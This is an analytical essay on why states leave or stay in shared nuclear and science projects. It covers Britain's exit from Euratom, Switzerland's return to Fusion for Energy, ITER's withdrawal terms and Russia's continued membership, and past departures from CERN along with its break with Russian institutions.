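The EU postponed Britain's exit from March 2019 after Parliament rejected the Withdrawal Agreement. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules and inspectors stayed until a transition period ended that December. The ONR used the extra 21 months to build towards Euratom's coverage, as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy reported in November 2019.

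The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over nuclear safeguards from Euratom at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, with a team that had grown from six people to 26. In 2021 it facilitated every safeguards activity the IAEA had planned in Britain, despite the pandemic, according to its *UK meets its international obligations in ONR's first year* (2022).

### What the new regime costs and how well it works

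The government first estimated the ONR's transitional costs at £10 million and later at £28 million. It told Parliament that the work had not become more expensive. The later figure included the cost of running the regime from April 2019 to December 2020, which earlier estimates had counted separately.

A broader official estimate put the costs over ten years at £63 million more than the benefits. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reviewed the regime, as the law required, in its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023). The government had expected the new rules to cost businesses about £1.3 million in total. Most of the operators that gave a figure put their own costs at £400,000 to £900,000 over two and a half years, so two operators in the middle of that range would together have spent about £1.3 million. Some of these figures may include the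 fees that the ONR began to charge in April 2022, but the department accepted that the original estimate might prove too low. No operator named a specific economic benefit.

The review concluded that the regime was "broadly successful". Of the operators and regulators who answered its questionnaire, 55% rated the regime moderately successful at matching Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, and 33% rated it very successful, though these percentages could come from as few as nine replies. Operators complained most about the new accountancy and control plans, which took a lot of staff time and which they thought the ONR enforced inconsistently. The government has since proposed amendments that would also remove the rules for the changeover, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*.

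The IAEA's conclusions about Britain's safeguards in 2021 and 2022 are better evidence because the agency is independent. But they cover only the sites it selected, so they cannot show whether the ONR matches Euratom at the other sites, where a national regulator has replaced an outside one. The Commission could enforce safeguards by taking Britain to the Court of Justice, whereas the IAEA can withdraw its support or report Britain to the UN Security Council, where Britain has a veto.

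Losing outside inspection matters less in Britain than it would in most countries, because Britain already has nuclear weapons and little reason to divert civil material to make more. If Germany left Euratom and only its own regulator checked its plutonium, its neighbours would be far more worried, and the IAEA would have to inspect much more.

### JET and the research programme Britain did not rejoin

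JET needed a new contract because the Commission's funding was due to end before the future relationship was settled. In 2017 the British government promised to pay its share until the end of 2020 if the Commission extended the contract. The two sides signed an extension on 27 March 2019, two days before Britain was then due to leave. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy said that the contract would run to the end of 2020 whatever happened in the exit negotiations, and that it protected more than 500 jobs.

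After the contract ended, Britain kept JET running with European scientists for another three years. In October 2023 the machine produced 69 megajoules of fusion energy from about 0.2 milligrams of fuel, a record at the time. It ran its last experiments that December. JET was forty years old, and much of its later work had been to prepare for ITER, so it might have closed around the same time if Britain had stayed in Euratom.

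In 2019 the government's preferred plan was to join the next Euratom research programme as an associate and to remain in Fusion for Energy. The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for this, but the EU held up Britain's association with its research programmes during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. After the two sides settled the dispute in 2023, Britain joined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, from January 2024. It declined to join the Euratom programme and instead promised up to £650 million for a national fusion programme until 2027, saying that the British fusion industry preferred this.

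The government has since increased its spending. Its latest plan is a "record" £2.5 billion investment, according to nuclear-news' *UK to sign nuclear fusion AI pact with US* (2026). The European Commission allotted €330 million to Euratom's fission and fusion research for 2026 and 2027, according to its *EU to invest €330 million to accelerate fusion energy*. The two sums cover different periods and the EU pays for ITER separately, but Britain does not need Euratom's money to do fusion research.

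Britain has also found partners elsewhere. One part of the national programme is research on how to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most planned fusion reactors need as fuel. In July 2026 an American company became the first foreign participant in this research, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026). That September, British and American government laboratories agreed to explore linking their computing resources for fusion research.

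Britain and the EU have grown closer in other fields. Britain is due to join Erasmus+, the student exchange programme, in 2027. Their November 2026 summit mainly produced a youth scheme, linked carbon markets and easier trade in food (Edwicker 2026, *FAQ*). In December 2025 the joint committee on British participation in EU programmes discussed Horizon Europe and its successor at length, but Euratom does not appear in its minutes.

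Britain could still return to Euratom research. The European Commission's proposal for the 2028–2032 programme would let non-EU countries join as associates (Evroux, 2026, *Research and innovation*). But researchers may need time to rebuild partnerships. Two years after Britain rejoined the EU's main research programme, its participation was still below its 2014–2020 average (European Commission, 2025, *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*). British officials attributed this partly to the uncertainty of 2021–2023.

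### Switzerland's exclusion and return

Switzerland, which has never belonged to the EU, lost its place in European fusion research at the same time as Britain but has since regained it. It began cooperating with Euratom on fusion in 1979, became an associate of the whole Euratom research programme in 2004, and joined Fusion for Energy when the agency opened in 2007.

In May 2021 the Swiss government abandoned negotiations with the EU on a broad agreement about their relations. Switzerland's association with the EU's research programmes had to be renegotiated for each new budget period, and the EU then declined to renew it. Switzerland had not withdrawn from anything, but it was outside Fusion for Energy from 2021 to 2025. Neither Switzerland nor Britain could rely on ITER's own exit rules, because Euratom, rather than either country, is the party to the ITER agreement.

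Switzerland and the EU signed a new agreement on 10 November 2025, and Switzerland became a full member of Fusion for Energy again on 1 January 2026. According to E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026), Swiss companies can now bid for the agency's contracts, Swiss nationals can work there, and Switzerland has a seat on its governing board. The agency invested nearly €5.6 billion between 2018 and 2024, or about €800 million a year.

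Switzerland's return fits the argument that members stay in a shared project, or return to it, for its future benefits. Britain could have had the same benefits but turned them down. It had less to gain by returning because it had a much larger national programme than Switzerland and a growing private industry.

### What made the exit orderly

The switch from Euratom's safeguards to Britain's caused no known interruption in nuclear trade or in reporting to the IAEA. Article 50's two-year notice period gave the Office for Nuclear Regulation just enough time to meet international safeguards standards, which were lower than Euratom's. If Euratom had used the six-month notice period of the ABM and INF treaties, Britain's membership would have ended on 29 September 2017. The government introduced the Nuclear Safeguards Bill the following month, according to *Brexit*, a House of Lords report on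 energy security.

Britain had 45 months between giving notice and taking over from Euratom. The extra time came from Parliament's quarrels over Brexit and from a transition period that covered nearly all EU law, not from any extension for the sake of nuclear safeguards. A country that left only Euratom might not get that extra time.

Euratom's inspectors stayed until the last day, so the ONR could test its own system while Euratom's was still running. The IAEA inspected only some of Britain's sites, so it could not have filled a gap in inspections by itself. But its agreements with Britain gave foreign suppliers more than the British government's word to rely on.

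Both sides also wanted nuclear trade to continue. The French company EDF runs Britain's nuclear power stations, and Urenco, which enriches uranium in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, has British, Dutch and German owners. By late June 2018 negotiators had settled every Euratom article of the Withdrawal Agreement, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018), five months before they completed the rest.

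Britain and the EU negotiated over fusion research in the same years as safeguards, but with a different result. A gap in safeguards would have stopped nuclear trade within days, and neither side tried to use that threat to win concessions elsewhere. Delaying Britain's association with EU research did slower and less visible damage, so the EU could withhold association while the two sides argued about Northern Ireland. By the time the EU was ready to admit Britain to the fusion programme, the British government had decided not to join.

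## ITER: whether shared construction keeps members in

ITER, a fusion reactor of the same type as JET, is the best available test of whether states stay in a project they have helped to build. The United States and Canada left while ITER was only a design, and nobody has left since seven partners agreed in 2006 to build it. However, the 2006 agreement also made leaving legally harder, so the stricter terms might explain the difference just as well as the shared investment does.

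### Leaving the design phase

Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States started ITER's engineering design in July 1992 under the *Agreement on Cooperation in the Engineering Design Activities for the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (1992), which ran for six years. They split the work equally and staffed a joint team in Germany, Japan and California. Each promised money only "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", and none promised to build the reactor. Any party could use the finished design in a joint project or in its own national programme.

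When the six years ended in July 1998, Euratom, Japan and Russia agreed to continue for another three. The US Department of Energy wanted to sign too, but Congress would not consent. According to Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo*, the lack of a US signature could have ended the project, because the agreement would lapse unless all four parties extended it. The project's council met in Vienna and found a way to keep the teams at work until October.

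House and Senate negotiators insisted in a report, quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that the American commitment "extended only through fiscal year 1998". AIP also reported that Senate appropriators thought likely budgets made ITER's demise inevitable, and that their House counterparts doubted that the tokamak was the most promising technology. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson signed a one-year extension for the United States alone, but in late September his department called its staff home.

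Leaving ITER cost the United States little. Congress provided $12.2 million, according to Fusion Program Notes' *US ITER Participants Coming Home* (1998). About $4.2 million of that would bring the staff home and probably vacate the San Diego office, and about $8 million would finish some prototype parts. The full machine was then expected to cost $10 billion, so an equal quarter share would have been $2.5 billion. By leaving, the United States avoided that future bill and gave up a seat in a design project whose results it could use anyway. The machine had not been built, so the country had no stake in one to lose, and the other parties imposed no penalty.

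Rejoining cost the United States almost as little as leaving had. The remaining partners scaled the design back to a projected cost of $5 billion, and on 30 January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the country would return. *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (Physics Today, 2003) put the expected American share at about 10% of construction costs, or $500 million over eight years. The administration asked for $12 million for negotiations and supporting research in the first year.

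Helfer would see this as using exit to bargain, since American officials pressed for cheaper options in July 1998 and the redesigned machine was half the price. But the other three members also had budgets to protect, so they might have shrunk the design anyway.

Canada left for a different reason, as it mainly wanted to host ITER and had little to stay for once it could not. A private consortium had offered a site at Clarington, Ontario, in 2001, but the European Union and Japan then made offers with large government backing. Fusion Program Notes' *Canada Withdraws from ITER Negotiations* (2004) reprints a letter of December 2003 in which the minister said that Canada could not match them and would not take part as a non-host either. Canada signed a memorandum with ITER in April 2018 and later a cooperation agreement, and ITER was mainly interested in its tritium expertise, according to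 World Nuclear News' *Canada agrees to participate in ITER fusion project*. A country can therefore work with ITER without paying a member's share, which makes it easier to stay outside.

### The terms of the 2006 agreement

China, India and South Korea joined the project before the seven partners signed the current treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. Its text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), differs from the 1992 agreement on nearly every point that affects a decision to leave.

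| | Design agreement, 1992 | ITER Agreement, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Six years | 35 years, extendable by up to ten |
| Contributions | Equal shares of design work and research, if legislatures provided the money | Agreed shares of construction, in components, staff and cash |
| Withdrawal | No clause | None in the first ten years, and none at all for Euratom as host |
| Notice | None specified | Takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the party gives notice |
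| What a leaver keeps | The design and data | Licences already granted |
| What a leaver owes | Nothing specified | Its share of construction, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation |

Euratom pays 45.46% of construction and the other six members pay 9.09% each. Members contribute much of this in kind, as finished components built by their own industries. The partners agreed in advance what each package of components was worth, in an accounting unit equal to $1,000 at January 1989 prices, and a member receives that credit whatever the package costs to make. Most of the money goes to firms at home, which makes the budget easier to defend and gives companies and institutes a reason to want it to continue.

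A member pays an eleventh of the cost and gets access to nearly all the knowledge. Members must license the project's inventions to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, they must offer licences on terms at least as good as those they give anyone else. Existing licences survive withdrawal, so a state that left could keep using what it already had. It would lose time on the machine, its seat on the Council (the project's governing body) and automatic rights to its former partners' later inventions.

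The treaty entered into force on 24 October 2007, so the ten-year ban on leaving ended in October 2017. A party need not give reasons or claim that its supreme interests are in danger. If it gave notice this month, it would leave at the end of 2027. If it waited until January, it would leave at the end of 2028.

### Whether leaving would pay today

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member with a one-eleventh share still has €600 million of construction to deliver, would later owe €700 million for running costs and €100 million for decommissioning, and would get €900 million of value from remaining a member. If it leaves before the machine starts, it still owes the €600 million. It would save €800 million in later costs but lose €900 million in value, so it does better to stay. If leaving also cancelled the construction debt, it would save €1.4 billion and would leave.

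Past spending is a sunk cost, so it does not count in calculating whether a member gains by staying in ITER, though the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) values the project's property, plant and equipment at €8.61 billion.

On these figures the debt clause keeps the member in, but only if the member expects the others to be able to collect. Under the treaty, disputes go to consultation, then mediation, and to arbitration only if the parties to the dispute agree. If the member expected to pay only half of what it owed, leaving would save it €1.1 billion, so it would leave. The other members would have little to seize except the components it had already delivered, which they would be using anyway.

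A member that leaves ITER during operation owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor, but one that leaves earlier apparently does not. The other six members will also pay a larger proportion of the costs during operation than they do now, because Euratom's share falls to 34%. A member with doubts would therefore do best to leave shortly before the reactor starts, when the others have the most invested in it.

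No member has left ITER since October 2017. This fits the view that shared construction keeps members in, but we would also expect it if all seven still wanted the machine for its own sake.

### What delay does to the reasons for staying

In 2006 the partners expected to spend €5 billion over ten years and start operating in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. They later aimed for a first plasma in 2018, and in 2016 the Council moved that to 2025. In November 2024 the Council adopted the general approach of a new plan, which added about €5 billion to the cost. The plan schedules the first fusion experiments with deuterium, the common heavy form of hydrogen, for 2035, and those with tritium, which should produce the 500 megawatts, for 2039.

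A benefit that arrives in 2039 is worth less to a government than one due in 2016. If the member in the example lowered its estimate of the benefits from €900 million to €700 million, it would leave even with the debt clause in place. It might well lower its estimate that far if private companies built working fusion reactors first.

The delays have also used up much of the treaty's term. It expires in October 2042, and its last five years are for shutting the machine down, unless the partners and France agree on a shorter period, so experiments would stop in October 2037, two years before those with tritium are due to begin. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but must decide unanimously by October 2036. Even the full extension would allow only about twelve years of research after 2035, while the ITER Organization's *ITER Members* describes a plan for twenty. A longer extension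 would need an amendment that all seven members ratify. Every member, including any that has paid late, will therefore have a veto over whether the machine does the work it was built for.

Construction has gone better recently. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early and expected to install the last in about a year. Funding has been more difficult. The EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2026) wrote in August that the Council had approved compulsory staff cuts, and that the European Commission was negotiating a substantial extra contribution to ITER in the EU's next long-term budget.

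### Paying less instead of leaving

The United States could not lawfully leave before October 2017, but Congress could decline to pay. In December 2007, two months after the treaty took effect, Congress gave ITER $10.7 million of the $160 million the president had requested (Fusion Program Notes, *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding*, 2007). The treaty has no penalty for falling behind on contributions, and the United States remained a full member. India also withheld cash contributions for several years while continuing to deliver components.

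Withholding money can be more attractive than leaving. In the earlier example, leaving would have cost the member a net €100 million. If it stays but withholds €300 million, and the resulting delay lowers the value of its membership from €900 million to €850 million, it gains €250 million. If it pays the arrears later, it has gained only time, but legislatures that set budgets every year often want that. The limit on underpaying is that other members may do the same, and if all seven held back money, the machine would not be built.

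The ITER Organization (2025) lists what each member had contributed by the end of 2024.

| Member | Cash paid, € million | Share of all cash | In-kind credit, thousand ITER units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 2,361 | 44.1% | 657 |
| United States | 581 | 10.9% | 110 |
| China | 505 | 9.4% | 190 |
| India | 496 | 9.3% | 185 |
| South Korea | 493 | 9.2% | 174 |
| Russia | 475 | 8.9% | 133 |
| Japan | 441 | 8.2% | 358 |

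By then India had paid about as much cash as the other small contributors, and the United States had paid more than any of them. This suggests that underpayment was mostly temporary. The United States had the lowest credit for components, but it was not necessarily late, because members' packages differ and fall due at different times. The table also leaves out the delays that late payments caused, which nobody can separate from those caused by the project's many engineering problems.

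A ban on withdrawal therefore does not ensure that members pay. Between 2007 and 2017 the ban kept the United States a member of ITER, but it could not make Congress fund the project. The ban may still have been useful, because a member in arrears can catch up, while one that had left would have had to negotiate its way back, as the United States did in 2003.

### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU shut Russia out of its main research programmes, including Euratom's, and CERN ended its cooperation too. Russia remained a full member of ITER. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) attributes this partly to the fact that a country may leave ITER but the others cannot expel it.

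The other members have no good legal way to stop working with Russia. Ending the treaty requires the consent of every party, including Russia. Expelling Russia for a material breach would require the consent of all the other members, including China and India. Invading Ukraine did not breach the ITER Agreement, though diverting ITER technology to weapons would, because Article 20 restricts it to peaceful purposes. Euratom has the strongest political reason to stop working with Russia, but it is the only member that can never withdraw.

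Russia also makes parts that the machine needs. Its contribution covers 25 systems, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies have worked on them, according to *俄庫爾恰托夫研究所所長* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The systems include parts of the inner wall and of the divertor, which takes the most intense heat, as well as measuring instruments and gyrotrons, which heat the gas with microwaves.

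Changing suppliers at ITER can take years. In 2016 the partners moved two of the nine sections of the reactor vessel from Europe to South Korea, which was already making two others. South Korea delivered its first section in 2020 and its last in November 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Replacing Russian parts might take as long, and the 2016 transfer was between two willing partners.

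Sanctions have complicated Russia's continued membership. The EU closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships in 2022 and cut large Russian banks off from the main international payment network, so both components and money have needed other routes or exemptions. The treaty lets any member refuse to send equipment or technology if its own export controls forbid it, so Western governments can withhold sensitive items from Russia without breaching the treaty. However, they cannot stop Russia using the licences it already holds.

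ITER has since moved closer to Russian institutions. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, on research, training and information exchange, and in July Russia's science minister visited the site with a large delegation. Andersen reported in September that several members of the European Parliament had asked whether the EU planned to phase out its dependence on Russia in the project. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described the reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma for Brussels, now that fusion has become a strategic priority.

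At a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg in early December, Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said the project could not do without Russia and would stop if the parts it was waiting for did not arrive, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), which relayed the state agency TASS. Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of the Kurchatov Institute, told a session there that Russians would hold several posts in ITER's management, Sputnik reported.

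Both reports come from Russian media at an official Russian event, and ITER's own documents support only some of their claims. The accounts confirm Russia's share and its continuing payments, and show that a Russian sat on the audit board that approved them in April 2025, alongside an American and a European. The ITER Council said in a 2025 statement, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, that on-schedule deliveries showed the support of all members. But Kovalchuk cannot decide appointments, because the Council makes senior ones on the director-general's proposal.

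The Russian headline also goes further than Bécoulet did. He said nobody else supplies what Russia supplies. The same is true of almost every member's packages, because the partners divided the work that way. The article's claim that Russia's components have no equivalent is doubtful, since Japan, Europe and India also make gyrotrons for ITER.

Some people see this record as resilience. The project grew out of talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1980s, and its founders meant it to outlast political quarrels. American, European, Chinese and Russian engineers have kept working on the machine together through a war in Europe. Critics in the European Parliament see the record as dependence, because the EU pays the largest share of a machine that a sanctioned state could delay and has to share the resulting inventions with that state on equal terms.

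The critics are right that the EU had no lawful way to remove Russia from ITER. That spoils what would otherwise be a good test of whether joint investment keeps members in. As the theory predicts, the EU ended research cooperation with Russia where it would lose little and kept it where it would lose a lot. But removing Russia from ITER would have been illegal as well as damaging to the EU, and the record doesn't show which of these explains why Russia stayed.

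Russia's own conduct is more informative, because it has been free to leave since 2017. It has stayed, and there is no sign in ITER's accounts that it has used its deliveries to extract concessions. It had good reasons to stay, since most of its contribution pays Russian companies, it receives the results of the whole project, and ITER is one of the few large Western-hosted projects that still admit it. If it stopped delivering, the parts it had already built would sit unused in France. Russia's hold over the project should weaken as the remaining parts arrive, though gyrotrons and instruments will need spares and repairs for as long as the machine runs.

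Phasing out dependence on Russia, as the members of the European Parliament suggested, would be difficult. The Council can transfer a package between members only if those members consent, so Russia would have to agree to give up its packages. Europe could instead pay for duplicates, on top of the extra contribution the Commission is already trying to secure.

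## CERN: members who left, and the end of cooperation with Russia

A member can leave CERN without giving a reason by writing to the president of the Council, the body in which member governments make the laboratory's decisions. Only Yugoslavia and Spain have left since CERN's convention took effect in 1954, and Spain later rejoined. Over the same period, CERN has grown from 12 members to 25. This record counts against the view that an accord must make leaving legally hard, and fits better with the view that an accord can rely on the benefits a member would lose.

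### What the convention requires of members

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), richer members pay more. Every three years the Council sets each member's share of the budget according to its average net national income over the latest three years on record. The Council may cap the share any member pays towards a programme, and it may reduce a member's dues in special circumstances, such as low income per person. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

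This gives small members a lot of power over large members' money. In 1969 West Germany, Britain, France and Italy paid 78% of the budget, and the other eight members paid 22%. A budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, so the eight could have passed one against the votes of the four. The right to leave gives large contributors some protection, because a majority that spent too freely would risk losing the members that paid for most of the budget. Helfer describes this bargaining power, and a large contributor may benefit from it without threatening to leave.

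Article XII barred withdrawal for the convention's first seven years, which ended in September 1961. A member can now give notice at any time and leaves at the end of the following calendar year, the same rule as ITER's. Since 1971 the Council has also been able to set a minimum period of participation in a programme, such as building a new accelerator, and a limit on the programme's spending during that period. A member cannot leave during the period, but any participant can veto an increase in the spending limit.

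A CERN member that owes more than two years' dues loses its vote, unless two-thirds of all members accept that the cause was beyond its control. The same majority can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations. The ITER Agreement has neither rule.

### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia was one of CERN's 12 founders, but it struggled to pay its contributions. In 1958 the finance committee discussed a paper titled *Measures Arising from the Partial Failure of Greece and Yugoslavia to Pay*. Around 1959 Yugoslavia asked for associate membership instead. According to the timeline in CERN's *Member states*, it warned the other members informally in May 1961 and gave formal notice on 29 September, exactly seven years after the convention took effect. It left at the end of that year.

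Yugoslavia gave notice as soon as the ban on leaving ended, which suggests that the ban had some effect. But the country still could not pay, so the ban did little for the other members except delay its exit. Greece had also fallen behind on its payments but stayed, and in 1969 it was paying 0.6% of the budget.

Yugoslavia became an observer, which let it attend Council meetings without a vote. Its exit hurt industry as well as research. The Croatian engineering firm Končar delivered 96 magnets to CERN between 1960 and 1964, but the orders stopped after the country left, according to Brigljević's *Hrvatska na CERN-u od 1954. do danas* (2024). Blinc and Cindro reported in *Physics in Yugoslavia* (1971) that Yugoslav research in high-energy physics had come to a standstill by 1971. Leaving CERN was probably not the only cause, because the country's nuclear physicists were also short of money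 and had ageing equipment.

Spain joined CERN in 1961, when Francisco Franco's government wanted to end the country's diplomatic isolation. The government did little to build up the laboratories that Spanish physicists needed to make use of CERN. The Council cut Spain's dues by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. Spain then asked for a 35% cut from 1967. The finance committee rejected that request, but Spain obtained a smaller cut.

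Between 1966 and 1968 Spain's annual dues rose from 5.9 million to 9.6 million Swiss francs because CERN's total spending was growing. Spain's share of the budget stayed at about 3.4%. The members were also planning a much larger accelerator. The Spanish government expected its dues to rise by more than three-quarters in 1969 alone.

Spain had also offered a site for the new accelerator near El Escorial, outside Madrid. A government commission recommended staying in CERN only if Spain won the site, while the finance ministry wanted to leave either way. Similarly, Canada later left ITER when it could not be the host.

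Spain gave notice of withdrawal but in 1968 asked the Council to suspend it while the government looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it told CERN that it had found none, and its membership ended retroactively on 31 December 1968. Amendments to the convention that took effect in 1971 made the new accelerator a separate programme, which members could decline to join. Spain might have stayed if it could have remained in the existing laboratory without paying for the new machine.

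The withdrawal badly damaged Spain's experimental groups, which needed an accelerator. Some of their leaders moved to France or to private companies, and officials merged much of the Valencia group into the Madrid group. Theorists, who needed no large machines, carried on much as before. The Madrid group survived partly because physicists at CERN kept helping it, and in 1972 it began another experiment with CERN.

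Spain applied to return when the cost of membership had become more predictable. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reported that CERN's budget would stay flat, after inflation, for the next four years. Any member could have vetoed the application, so returning was legally harder than leaving. Spain became a member again in 1983, and CERN credits its return with reviving the country's high-energy physics.

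### Austria's eleven days

On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN, a few months before its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was due to start experiments. Austria paid CERN about €16 million a year. That was 2% of CERN's budget but 70% of Austria's spending on international cooperation in the natural sciences, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009). Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and on five smaller international projects, including the European Southern Observatory and an X-ray laser in Hamburg.

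Physicists predicted that their field would fade away in Austria within five to ten years if the country left CERN. *Hahn's False Move* (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009) lists what else Austria stood to lose. More than 185 Austrians worked at CERN, and Austrian firms were running over 30 CERN-funded projects. An Austrian insurer covered the health of CERN's staff, and one physicist said the contract brought in two and a half times the country's annual dues. That comparison overstates Austria's gain, because insurers pay out most of their revenue in claims.

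More than 32,000 people signed a petition against leaving. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, who led the other party in the governing coalition, said his ministers would not vote for withdrawal. The decision needed a unanimous vote, so Hahn gave up the plan. Austria had not sent CERN formal notice. If it had done so that month, it would have remained a member until the end of 2010, with time to reverse the decision.

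CERN's exit terms therefore had little to do with the outcome. Austria stayed because the people who benefited from membership were well organised and because one coalition party could block the other. Spain in the 1960s had far fewer physicists who used CERN, and its dictatorship could more easily ignore them.

### What members have that outsiders lack

Hahn described the withdrawal as a "pause" and noted that about 30 states worked with CERN without being members. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and scientists from non-member states can take part in its experiments through their universities and institutes. Russia never joined, but about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). This openness weakens the threat of losing access,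 and any "CERN for AI" that published its models would have the same problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member pays CERN €16 million a year and receives research worth €20 million, plus jobs, contracts and influence worth €10 million. If leaving meant losing all of this, the country would save €16 million and lose €30 million, so it would stay. If its scientists could still do three-quarters of their research at CERN as outsiders, it would lose only €15 million (€5 million in research and €10 million in other benefits), so it would gain by leaving. But if CERN then charged the country's institutes €2 million a year towards the experiments, leaving would save only €14 million, and the country would do better to stay.

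The numbers are close enough that openness could lead some members to leave, but openness also brings in money. CERN slides from 2021 list Japan, Russia and the United States as observers because of their large financial contributions to the collider. Only members vote on the budget, and they have better chances of jobs and contracts. *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009) reported that Austrian researchers feared becoming "second-class" citizens at the laboratory.

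CERN also survived because the members that left were small. Spain had been paying 3.4% of the budget, so the others could replace its money by paying about 3.5% more each. If West Germany had left instead, with 23% of the budget, the others would have had to pay 30% more or cut the programme. None of the four largest contributors has ever left, so nobody knows whether CERN could withstand losing one. Its easy exit terms may have lasted partly because the largest contributors wanted the laboratory regardless of those terms.

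### Ending cooperation with Russia

CERN first signed a cooperation agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967. By 2022 its cooperation with Russia depended on a 2019 agreement that ran for five years and then renewed automatically unless either side gave written notice at least six months before the end. CERN could therefore end the cooperation lawfully without proving that Russia had breached anything.

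On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. In June it said it intended to let its agreement with Russia lapse, though CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, spoke of "leaving the door ajar" in case conditions changed, as Research Professional News reported. Conditions did not change, and the Council confirmed the decision in December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024. Under the same decision, relations with institutions in Belarus would end on 27 June 2024, when that country's agreement expired.

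The Council ended cooperation with Russian institutions but did not exclude people by nationality, so Russian scientists with posts elsewhere could stay. About 90 people found new affiliations in Europe or the United States. The laboratory gave priority to those who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against its government, and to those whose work was needed for the accelerator or the experiments. By November 2024 about 350 scientists still had ties to Russian institutes, according to Odessa Journal's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) is ending its cooperation with* (2024). About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

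The other partners also had to replace what Russia would have provided. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, told Physics Today that this came to 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. Teams had more than two years after the June 2022 announcement to hand over the knowledge and tasks of their Russian colleagues. Mnich thought the handover had mostly succeeded, but that science might suffer in some cases.

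### The institute at Dubna

Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists came from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member states, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and has its own agreement with CERN. In 1959, during the Cold War, the two laboratories agreed to exchange scientists, and in 2014 each gave the other observer status.

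CERN kept its agreement with JINR when the one with Russia ended, but it barred new joint projects and allowed only scientists already involved with CERN to take part. Opponents said that JINR was effectively Russian. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's largest experiments, noted that about 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia. JINR also worked with at least 78 Russian institutes that Western countries or Japan had put under sanctions for supplying the military. President Vladimir Putin held a meeting on defence at JINR in June 2024.

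Supporters of CERN's link with JINR said that it kept a channel open and that JINR's other members had not invaded anyone. The restrictions weaken the first argument over time, because no new scientists can join and the channel will close as the current ones retire or move on.

The agreement with JINR in Dubna would, if anything, have been legally easier to end than the one with Russia. According to Council papers of June 2022, the decision on the Russian agreement needed two-thirds of all member states (CERN (2022)), while the decision on the JINR agreement needed only a simple majority of those voting (CERN (2022)). The Council kept the JINR agreement anyway, so easy exit terms do not by themselves lead governments to leave.

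### Arguments over cutting ties

The Council's reason was that CERN had always treated collaboration across borders as a driver for peace, and that one country's aggression against another ran counter to this. Many scientists who supported the break added that Russian institutes had publicly backed the war and that some did military work. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024) reported, and the Council hardly disputed that its motive was political.

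Critics inside CERN thought the laboratory was giving up one of its purposes. Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, wanted to preserve contact with Russian scientists. Cold War history supports this view, since cooperation with Soviet scientists survived the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Gerson Sher, who spent decades promoting Soviet-American scientific exchange for the US government, replied that the war in Ukraine was "a hot war" and that relations would resume when it ended.

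The two sides also disagree about what isolation does to young Russian physicists. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who now works in Hamburg, warned that they might turn to China or use their skills for the Russian military. Nobody has good evidence yet on how many have done either. Losing access to a particle collider will do little to weaken Russia's army, so the case for ending cooperation depends mainly on whether CERN should refuse to work with institutions that support the war.

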